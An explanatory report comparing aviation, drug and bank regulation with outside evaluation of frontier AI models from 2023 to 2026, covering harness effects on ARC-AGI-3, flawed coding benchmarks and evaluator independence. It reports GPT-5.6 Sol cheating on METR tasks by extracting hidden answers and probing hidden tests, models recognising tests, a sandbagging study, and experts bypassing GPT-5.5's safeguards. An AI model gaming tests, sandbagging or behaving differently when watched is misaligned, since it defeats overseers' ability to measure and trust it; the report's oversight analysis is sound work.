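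To certify a new model, Boeing and the FAA first agree which safety rules apply. Boeing then writes plans for showing compliance with each rule, for example by analysis, simulation or flight test. The FAA decides which compliance findings to make itself and which to delegate. For a delegated finding, a Boeing employee with FAA authority reviews the evidence from other Boeing employees and decides whether the design complies. The FAA still issues the final certificate.

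Boeing could write the plan, carry out the test and make the official finding itself. In computer security certification, by contrast, a vendor writes its own Security Target but an outside laboratory checks the product against it. The FAA also delegated more as the MAX project went on, from 28 of 87 certification plans early in the project to 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

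### What the 737 MAX inquiries found

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down automatically in some conditions. In October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight repeatedly triggered the software, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. In March 2019 the same software contributed to an Ethiopian Airlines crash that killed 157.

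Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, and limited it to moving the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The new version could activate on a single sensor's reading. The inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who decided on pilot training said they did not.

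Boeing had tested what would happen if MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, moved the tail by mistake. A 2019 National Transportation Safety Board report found that the simulator tests reproduced only the unwanted movement and left out the warnings that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time. In the two 737 MAX crashes, the crews had to deal with several alarms while trying to work out why the nose kept dropping.

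Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within a few seconds. This assumption helped it classify the failure as less than catastrophic, and FAA rules do not allow a single fault to cause a catastrophic failure. But in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic, according to the House transportation committee's final report of September 2020. At least four of the employees who acted for the FAA knew of this test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA.

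Boeing also had a commercial reason to say little about the MCAS software. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots who already flew the 737 needed simulator training for the MAX. In March 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials about how the software worked. Prosecutors charged one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

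Some of the blame belongs to the FAA. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found that information about MCAS had reached the agency in fragments, through groups that did not talk to one another enough. It also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on some of its employees who acted for the FAA. The House committee described cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nothing changed. The FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to respond. It had the power to ground the aircraft, but let them keep flying while Boeing worked on the software and grounded them only after the second crash.

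### The 2020 certification law

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed some of its terms. The FAA must now approve each employee whom a manufacturer selects to act on the agency's behalf, and managers who interfere with these employees' work can face civil penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems that can move the aircraft without a pilot's command, including later changes to those systems. The FAA must also check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates a finding on a critical design feature.

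These rules address what went wrong with MCAS fairly directly, although they still depend on the manufacturer to report what it knows. The Act also required an outside panel to review Boeing's safety culture and its delegated unit. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced opportunities for retaliation but not removed them.

Another part of the Act showed how hard it can be to enforce a deadline when a manufacturer has aircraft awaiting approval. It barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for alerting crews to faults. Boeing had not finished certifying two more versions of the MAX by then, so Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements to the MAX.

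The FAA can also take delegated work back. From late 2019 it inspected every new MAX itself before issuing the certificate that allows an individual aircraft to fly. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some of these certificates, with the FAA and Boeing taking alternate weeks.

### When each regulator could intervene, and what it could refuse

| | Before the firm's test | During or after the test | What the regulator could refuse |
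|---|---|---|---|
| Bank models | Approve the rating system | Inspect the model, demand changes, apply a floor | Use of the model to set capital |
| Drug trials | Object to the protocol or agree to it in advance | Stop the trial, reanalyse the data | Permission to sell the drug |
| Aircraft | Agree the rules and plans, decide what to delegate | Take back findings, ground the aircraft | Certification of the design |

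If a supervisor rejects a bank's model, the bank can keep lending and use fixed risk weights to calculate its capital requirement. The supervisor can therefore reject a model without closing the bank, and US regulators could propose ending the use of credit models altogether. The FDA and the FAA have no such alternative, so their refusal keeps a product off the market. This makes refusal more powerful but also more harmful to patients, airlines and the company.

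The FDA had the best protection against a firm that changed its test after seeing the results, because it held the original protocol and could examine the data. The FAA had similar legal power over the MAX and could have asked to see more. But it had delegated many of the findings, and the relevant staff did not know that MCAS had been made stronger, so they had no reason to ask about it. The FAA's right to refuse a certificate was of little use against a danger that Boeing had not properly tested or fully disclosed.

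Only the bank supervisors gave different firms the same test to see how much their answers differed. They could do this cheaply because many banks lend to the same governments and companies. Drug regulators would need new trials, often with thousands of patients, to compare rival drugs this way.

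## AI evaluations from 2023 to 2026: how test conditions change the result

An American AI developer can release a model without a regulator's approval, so the model's testing before release depends largely on the developer's own safety framework. Anthropic and OpenAI published such frameworks in 2023. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish their own.

A company's framework lists the risks the company will test for, such as help with making biological weapons, and sets a threshold of ability for each. The company's own staff then test whether a model has crossed a threshold. If it has, they add safeguards and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The company therefore chooses what is tested and what counts as passing, and it can change either.

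OpenAI applied its framework to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. It judged that the model met its "Critical" threshold for hacking and was the first model it had released to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi gave OpenAI credit for admitting the self-improvement finding. He was less comfortable with OpenAI's finding that the model showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was in a test. Such a model may behave better in tests than in ordinary use.

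Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the point at which its models let it make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in August 2026 that it had not reached this point, and invited METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

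Britain's AI Security Institute chose what to test from the start, focusing on the risks with the greatest potential for harm and on subjects where a government had special expertise, such as national security. It also said it hoped, in the long term, to set its own thresholds and define in advance which results would cross them. It still had to work with the companies to test models before release.

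### What outside assessors do, and who chooses the content

An outside assessor can repeat a developer's tests, review its methods or run a different test. The Frontier Model Forum calls the first two "confirmation" and the third "robustness". OpenAI also asks experts to try a model on problems from their own field.

| Assessment | Who chooses the content | Who sets the conditions |
|---|---|---|
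| Repeating the developer's test | Developer | Developer |
| Reviewing its method | Developer, after hearing advice | Developer, after hearing advice |
| Independent test | Assessor, usually within a risk area agreed with the developer | Assessor, within the access the developer allows |
| Expert trial | Experts choose the scenarios, the developer chooses the question | Mostly the developer |

To repeat a test properly, assessors need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. They usually repeat only tests whose results are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. Repeating a test can expose a mistake in how the developer ran it, or a score that changes with slight rewording of a prompt, but it is unlikely to show that the developer should have run a different test.

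Someone who reviews a developer's test methods can notice that a test is missing or unsuitable. For example, a developer might use questions about pathogens to judge whether a model could help make a weapon, when the questions measure general microbiology. But reviewers who never run the test will miss faults that appear only when it runs. Some reviewers read the developer's whole safety case and look for weak steps, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

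In an independent test, assessors write the tasks and choose the methods, but the developer still influences what is tested because it decides whom to invite. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of hacking, laboratory planning, deception and long periods of unsupervised work. It gave the hacking and biology testers versions of the model with and without safeguards. If they had only had the version with safeguards, they might have measured how often the model refused to help instead of how much it could do. Several organisations could also read the model's written reasoning, which might help them detect whether it was underperforming on purpose.

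In its expert trials, OpenAI gave biology specialists a version of its model that answers any request, however harmful. The specialists invented their own scenarios and scored how much the model would help someone like themselves, compared with a novice. Such scores depend heavily on who is on the panel.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that repeating or reviewing a few tests may be enough for a model far from any threshold, while a model near one might also need independent tests. This saves effort, but developers usually measure that distance with their own tests. If those tests understate a model's abilities, the model also gets a lighter outside check.

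### ARC-AGI-3: one model and two harnesses

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models learn unfamiliar tasks, controls more of its testing than most outside evaluators do. It writes the tasks, sets the conditions, runs the tests and publishes the results. It accepts and discloses donations from AI developers, and its rules bar donors from changing or delaying a result. If it tests a model before release, it must publish the results within 30 days of the release.

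The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of simple games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. A model's score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it needs compared with a human player.

In the summer of 2026 an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's staff studied its attempts and attributed the low score to the harness (OpenAI, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest part of a game's record once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of deleting it, a method called "compaction", Sol's score on the public set of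 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

ARC Prize had chosen a plain harness on purpose, so that models from different developers would face the same interface. When it tested GPT-6 Astra in September, it used a plain Standard harness and added a second one, the Provider Adapter, with the two features that OpenAI had recommended. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores at six levels of reasoning effort:

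| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort did. Astra scored far higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The best adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so differences of one or two points in the last column may be due to chance.

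The second set of scores is more useful to a customer who plans to use Astra with OpenAI's own software, and the first is more useful to someone comparing Astra with a rival. A score reported without its test conditions can mislead. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", and many reports compared this with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the plain harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admitted that its own launch coverage made this comparison. The comparable figures are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which is still a very large improvement.

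According to the same article, Fortune found that OpenAI changed five scores in the announcement after publishing it. Sol's score on ExploitBench, a hacking test, rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher score came from a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell. OpenAI said that most scores vary by a few points with the model version, the harness and the run. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI thought such late changes were routine, but suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published score.

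A safety test could produce the same pattern as ARC-AGI-3, which does not test safety. Suppose a standard required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80% on a fixed set of dangerous tasks. With results like Astra's, the developer would need the safeguards under one harness but not the other. If the standard let the developer choose the harness, it would in effect let the developer decide whether the requirement applied.

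Making everyone use the same harness would solve that problem, but it would affect some models more than others. A model trained to rely on its saved reasoning loses more when the harness discards it. Retaining that reasoning, together with compaction, nearly tripled Sol's score. Astra's rose by about 60%, but that brought it close to the maximum. These figures come from different sets of games, but they suggest that a simple formula is unlikely to convert scores from one harness to another.

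A fixed harness can also go out of date while the model stays the same. Nvidia built a harness that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to completing every level, according to The Next Web. On a test of dangerous abilities, a score from the weaker harness would have been falsely reassuring, because an attacker could use a stronger one. The AI Security Institute tries to match its elicitation to the attacker it is worried about, putting in more effort where that attacker would be skilled and well funded. It also improves its prompts and software on separate tasks from those in the final test, because otherwise it could tune the harness to the test and overstate what the model can do.

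Spending limits are also test conditions. ARC Prize's policy caps each run at $10,000, but the Astra runs cost between about $17,000 and $50,000. ARC Prize may have waived the cap or counted runs differently. If it had enforced the cap on every run in the table, Astra would have had less opportunity to finish the games. A body that enforces a cap on some models but not others is not testing them on equal terms.

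### GPT-5.6 Sol: three ways to count cheating

METR reports many of its results as a "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

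To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. If a task takes a person *t* minutes, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b·log₂ t)))

where *a* and *b* are the values that best fit the results. The chance is exactly one half when log₂ *t* equals *a*/*b*, so the horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*) minutes. Adding one to *a*/*b* doubles the horizon. A few different marks on the longest tasks can therefore change the estimate a great deal.

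Sol often cheated, at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests would check. METR (2026) calculated the horizon with three different treatments of these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
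|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

The largest estimate is about 24 times the smallest, although *a*/*b* in the formula rises only from about 9.4 to 14. METR considered none of the three estimates a robust measurement of what Sol could do.

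None of these treatments is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure can understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have managed the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with long, difficult work it avoided. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The right treatment also depends on the purpose of the test. If the concern is hacking, breaking into the test's hidden files is itself evidence of a dangerous skill.

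A standard could fix the tasks, the harness and the number of attempts and still leave this question open. If the standard required extra safeguards for models with a horizon above 40 hours, Sol would fall below that threshold under METR's usual rule and above it under either of the others. Writing the rule down in advance would stop a developer from choosing one after seeing the results, but it would not make the number accurate. METR distrusted the result its usual rule gave for Sol. METR also thinks that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so two evaluators who applied the same rule to the same tasks could still get different results.

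METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was not far ahead of existing models and that it fell below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The independent test's conclusion therefore depended partly on the developer's own threshold and data. OpenAI also had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR said that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

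Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities involved in AI research were also getting harder to measure. In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones to its tests, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes. One of the new tasks was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not find any of the models' designs useful. Tasks like this are harder to pass by finding a hidden answer, but people have to mark the work, so two evaluators who set the same task would need to agree on what counts as useful.

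### SWE-bench: flawed tasks under equal conditions

An evaluator can give every model the same conditions and still get a misleading result if the tasks are faulty. In 2023 academic researchers published SWE-bench, a coding test made from real problems that programmers had fixed in 12 open-source projects. The model is given a description of the problem and changes the code, and it passes if the change satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI thought many of the tasks were unfair, so it had three engineers check each of 1,699 tasks, and in 2024 it published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Developers across the industry then used this selection to report their progress.

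OpenAI later found that its own selection of tasks, SWE-bench Verified, was faulty too. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in at least 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one required a specific function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

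The share of flawed tasks is probably lower across all 500 than among the 138 OpenAI checked, because it chose tasks that models tended to fail. Still, the 82 flawed tasks it found make up about 16% of the whole set. If nobody could pass those 82 honestly and all the other tasks were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left very little room for a better model to score higher.

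Other faults made scores too high. The tasks and their solutions are public, so they can end up in training data. OpenAI tested one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and all three could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled the project's release notes, which described a setting that the hidden tests required. This inflation does not simply offset the effect of the unfair tests, because different models may have seen different answers.

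OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this test as well. An automated review with a final human check judged 200 tasks broken, while a separate group of engineers counted 249. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew OpenAI's recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model that passed 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some broken tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete solution could pass.

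According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, an outside group that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro over a different problem. It had found that some models copied answers from the projects' revision histories. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes using one simple harness for all models instead of each developer's own. This removed one source of unfairness, but the hidden tests could still reject correct answers.

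A standard with fixed content therefore needs a way to correct that content, and whoever chooses the corrections can change the results. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, of which 30 are suspect. Model A passes 60 of the 70 sound tasks and 10 of the suspect ones, scoring 70%. Model B passes 52 sound tasks and 25 suspect ones, scoring 77%. If the evaluator removes the suspect tasks, A leads 86% to 74%. The two reviews of SWE-bench Pro differed by 49 tasks, so even careful reviewers can disagree about which tasks to remove.

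OpenAI's audits are good evidence that a developer can find faults in a test that outsiders wrote. The company published examples that others could check, and it reported both leaked answers that had raised its own scores and unfair tests that had lowered them. But on coding tests and ARC-AGI-3, a developer gains from finding that its model deserved a higher score. On a test of dangerous abilities, a low score may suit the developer, so it would have much less reason to look for correct answers marked wrong.

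## Shared standards and laws for AI evaluators, 2025–2026

Harnesses, cheating and faulty tasks would cause less confusion if all evaluators handled them by the same rules. Between December 2025 and September 2026, evaluators, academics, OpenAI and a network of governments published six documents on how outside evaluation should work. In the same period, lawmakers and regulators in California and the European Union began to focus on the evaluators themselves.

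Two of the six documents come from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce, a nonprofit lab that tests AI models, founded and chairs the Forum. The Forum published the AEF-1 standard in December 2025 and an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, in September 2026. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed the letter.

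| Document | Author | Main subject | What it requires on test content |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 (December 2025) | AI Evaluator Forum | Conditions under which evaluators work, including independence | Not its subject |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) | Brundage and colleagues | Depth of audits, access, independence | Four categories of risk |
| Playbook (May 2026) | OpenAI | Test conditions and reporting | A description of the tasks |
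| Guidance on automated evaluation (July 2026) | International Network | Choosing and running tests | Reasons for the evaluator's choice |
| Open letter (September 2026) | AI Evaluator Forum | Access, independence, publication | "Priority risk areas", which it does not list |
| Priorities and principles (September 2026) | OpenAI | Scope, access, publication | Four areas, with details to be agreed |

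Many people worked on more than one of these. Conrad Stosz of Transluce chairs the Forum and co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, which has 48 authors. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, signed the Forum's letter. Evaluators and one developer have therefore written most of the rules that evaluators and developers are supposed to follow. They know the work best, but they also have an interest in rules that suit them, as vendors do when they help write a Common Criteria profile.

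### Independence from the company under test

AEF-1 bars companies from having organisational or financial control over the evaluators that test their systems. It also requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and includes a checklist of questions. METR, SecureBio and Transluce adopted it early, and METR published a completed checklist with a report on several developers in May 2026.

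The checklist includes a question about whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the Forum, points out that this question covers only current employment. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he describes a hypothetical founder who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation group with money from the company's investor. Halfway through an evaluation of his old company, his sister offers him a well-paid job there. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on the checklist would reveal any of this.

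He also gives real examples, including a member of the METR team assessing Anthropic who was discussing a job there. METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Another METR evaluator had recently left OpenAI, one of several companies METR was assessing, and the checklist in that report did not mention it. Scientific journals usually also ask about past competing interests. *PNAS*, for example, treats any from the previous 48 months as relevant.

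AEF-1 has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, and a conscientious evaluator would read it as covering a pending job offer. METR seems to have read it that way, since Bak-Coleman's source for the job discussions is the disclosure section of METR's report. But a less conscientious evaluator could answer every question on the form truthfully and still leave out the most important fact. Adding a question about the past few years and another about job offers would take almost no effort.

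Bak-Coleman's other main objection concerns competitors. AEF-1 forbids the company under test from controlling an evaluator, but requires only that the evaluator disclose a competitor's stake in it. Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If it did, AEF-1 would still allow the assessment, provided Goodfire disclosed the stake. A rival's influence would presumably make an evaluator too harsh. Harshness is less dangerous to the public than leniency, but it would distort a comparison between the two companies just as much.

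The Forum's letter proposes stricter conditions on this point. Embedded evaluators should not be owned or governed by any frontier AI company (one at the leading edge of the technology), have other significant business with such companies, or accept any payment that depends on their findings. A minority investment like Anthropic's might still be allowed, depending on what counts as ownership.

Under all of these rules, evaluators still want developers to invite them back. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California State Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". An evaluator with no financial stake in a developer can still soften a report for this reason. The letter proposes protecting evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits, and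 funding them in a way that continues after an unflattering report, but it does not say who would provide the money.

Financial auditing had the same problem. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Many AI evaluators are small, so losing one developer's business could hurt them more than losing one client would hurt a large accounting firm.

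Brundage and colleagues borrow several remedies from auditing. They want standard terms of engagement, so that a company cannot shop around for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. It would be a nonprofit that could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. AEF-1 has no such body, so only readers like Bak-Coleman can catch an evaluator that fills in the checklist carelessly.

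### Access and publication

The Forum's letter calls for access equivalent to what a developer's highly privileged employees have. An embedded evaluator would use the same systems, data, tools and offices as the senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, and could talk to employees one to one. The exceptions protect data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Four days after the letter, OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessment. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, they provide for access in proportion to the assessment, within limits set by law, security and intellectual property. Brundage and colleagues also want proportionate access, but they tie it to the scope of the audit and the confidence it is meant to provide, and they include records of how a company makes decisions and uses its computing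 power. Proportionate access makes sense because someone testing a model's knowledge of viruses doesn't need all of the company's records. Its effect depends on who judges what is proportionate. If the developer does, an evaluator who suspects a problem outside the agreed scope may have to ask the developer for permission to look for it.

The two sides are closer on publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles would give developers time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, and would let developers ask for redactions. The Forum also accepts redactions if they are limited in time and protect only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. It also says evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board. A board member who has seen the full findings can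 object if the company removes something from the public report merely because it is embarrassing.

A delay for repairs has a good precedent in computer security, where researchers often tell a vendor about a flaw before telling the public. But as with NIAP's certificates, readers who see only the repaired system cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one. Reports could avoid this by listing what the assessor found before the repairs and what remained after them.

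AEF-1 may be most useful as a form for reporting how much access an evaluator had. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce commits to documenting its working conditions under AEF-1, including a ban on publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The standard does not stop a developer from imposing such a ban, but if several evaluators fill in the same form, readers can see which developers restrict evaluators less.

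When critics complained that OpenAI's embedded assessors had too little access, OpenAI replied that there were no standards for embedded evaluations, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI was right that the industry had not agreed on a standard, but there were two proposals it could have adopted: AEF-1, which was nearly a year old, and the Forum's letter, which was two months old.

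### Test conditions

OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 is the most detailed of the six documents on how to run a test of a model that uses tools over many steps. In it, OpenAI divides the claims that an evaluation can support into three kinds and recommends different test conditions for each. Applied to hacking, the three kinds look like this:

- *The model can break into a certain kind of network.* The evaluator should use the strongest credible harness and the tools and budget that a capable user would have.
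- *Model A is better at this than model B.* The tasks, scoring and budget should be the same for both. The evaluator should use one shared harness, or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance.
- *The developer's safeguards stop people from using the model this way.* The evaluator should try the strongest attack that the relevant kind of attacker could mount.

A result obtained for one of these purposes can mislead when used for another, as the two sets of ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. If a standard or law only requires a developer to "evaluate" its model for hacking ability, the developer could run the comparison on a plain harness, get a low score and present it as evidence that the model is harmless. The rule would need to specify which kind of claim the developer has to support.

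Test budgets affect scores in the same way. OpenAI cites a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which models tried to break into simulated networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as a lower bound. That description is honest, but it makes a pass standard hard to apply. If a model must stay below 50% and scores 45% while still improving, the evaluator can't tell whether it would stay below 50% with a larger budget.

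Attackers also write their own software. In another test by the Institute, experts found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. They built a custom harness that applied it automatically throughout a long task. A tester who only typed requests into a chat window would have learned much less about what a determined attacker could do.

OpenAI also asks evaluators to check for five problems that can distort a score: cheating, refusals, leaked answers, faulty tasks and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). For example, METR cut its estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon from about 13 hours to about six after people reviewed the model's successes and disqualified those that came from cheating.

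Sandbagging is harder to check for. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly by indicating that a high score might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model answered correctly anyway. But in 52% of these samples, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised a test of its good behaviour, compared with none of the samples without that incentive. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model was honest or answered correctly because it suspected that its honesty was being tested.

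Finally, OpenAI wants each report to state the claim, the tasks, the exact system and safeguards, the budget, the elicitation methods and the validity checks. These are good requirements, and its own ARC-AGI-3 scores show why readers need them. OpenAI also offers its own coding software, Codex, as an example of a shared harness for comparing models from different developers. Rivals can inspect Codex because it is open source, but this suggestion deserves more caution because OpenAI's models may be better adapted to it than other companies' models are.

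The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote its guidance for evaluators who run existing tests that software can score. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects agreement between the national institutes to make evaluations easier to compare. The Network separates scoring from prompts and settings, which evaluators often treat as one part of a test. Scoring should always be the same for every model. Prompts and settings can vary if the aim is to find the most each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may confuse another.

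Two evaluators who follow the guidance should therefore mark answers by consistent rules within each study, but they may not work equally hard to get good answers from the model. The Network asks evaluators to record every change they make to a prompt, why they made it and how it affected the results. A second evaluator could at least see from this record how much effort the first one made.

Under the guidance, an evaluator should also define the ability to be measured, explain why the chosen tasks measure it, and check whether they are too easy or too hard to be informative. Using more tasks makes the score more precise. By a standard formula, if a model can pass half of all possible tasks of some type, its score will usually fall within about ten percentage points of 50% on a random sample of 100 tasks, and within about three points on a sample of 1,000. An evaluator who uses a short test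 to save money may therefore be unable to tell whether a model is above or below a threshold.

Automated evaluations often use another AI model to mark open-ended answers. The Network wants evaluators to compare a representative sample of these marks with human judgements. It also warns that a preference for automatic marking can lead evaluators to favour abilities that software can easily score over those they most need to measure.

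The Network's guidance leaves out many of the tests that matter most for dangerous models, including attacks on safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do something harmful, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also excludes tests of models that act over many steps, although the Network thinks much of its advice applies to them. OpenAI's playbook covers multi-step tests and safeguards but does not try to settle how to test for unwanted behaviour. So neither document helps much with the deception and loss of control that Apollo, METR and Transluce are now studying inside OpenAI.

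### What an evaluator has to test

In its letter, the Forum comes closest to a rule on what is tested when it asks developers to embed several evaluators "across a range of priority risk areas", but it does not name the areas. It also asks that evaluators be protected from retaliation when they choose reasonable methods, which would give them some freedom over how to test a risk once a developer has let them study it.

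OpenAI is more specific about content. Its document of September 2026 sets out four areas:

- the safety cases for training, evaluating and deploying its models;
- the safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour;
- dangerous abilities in chemistry, biology, hacking and AI self-improvement;
- serious incidents in which a model acted against its developer's intentions.

In the first area, OpenAI wants assessors to ask whether the evidence holds up, whether its staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether its training methods reward deception. A company that only wanted a favourable report would not have suggested such hard questions. OpenAI also says access should let assessors "identify risks we may have missed". But one of its principles is that both sides define and agree on the request before an assessment begins, so an assessor can challenge OpenAI's view of a risk more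 easily than it can add a risk that OpenAI does not want to discuss.

Safety cases could have some common content if all developers had to cover the same topics in them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful actions. Its draft guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, and the guidelines are for now one company's proposal.

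Brundage and colleagues cover more than OpenAI's four areas do. Their four categories are deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security (such as theft of a model) and harm that emerges from how people use AI, such as addiction or encouragement of self-harm. None of OpenAI's areas deals specifically with that last category. In each category, the auditor would check the company's claims and also judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

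This last comparison partly addresses the problem of a developer that makes no claim about a risk. If most developers test whether their models encourage self-harm, an auditor can criticise one that doesn't, even if its policies never mention the subject. The comparison works less well when the whole industry neglects a risk, because there is no best practice to compare against.

### Four levels of assurance

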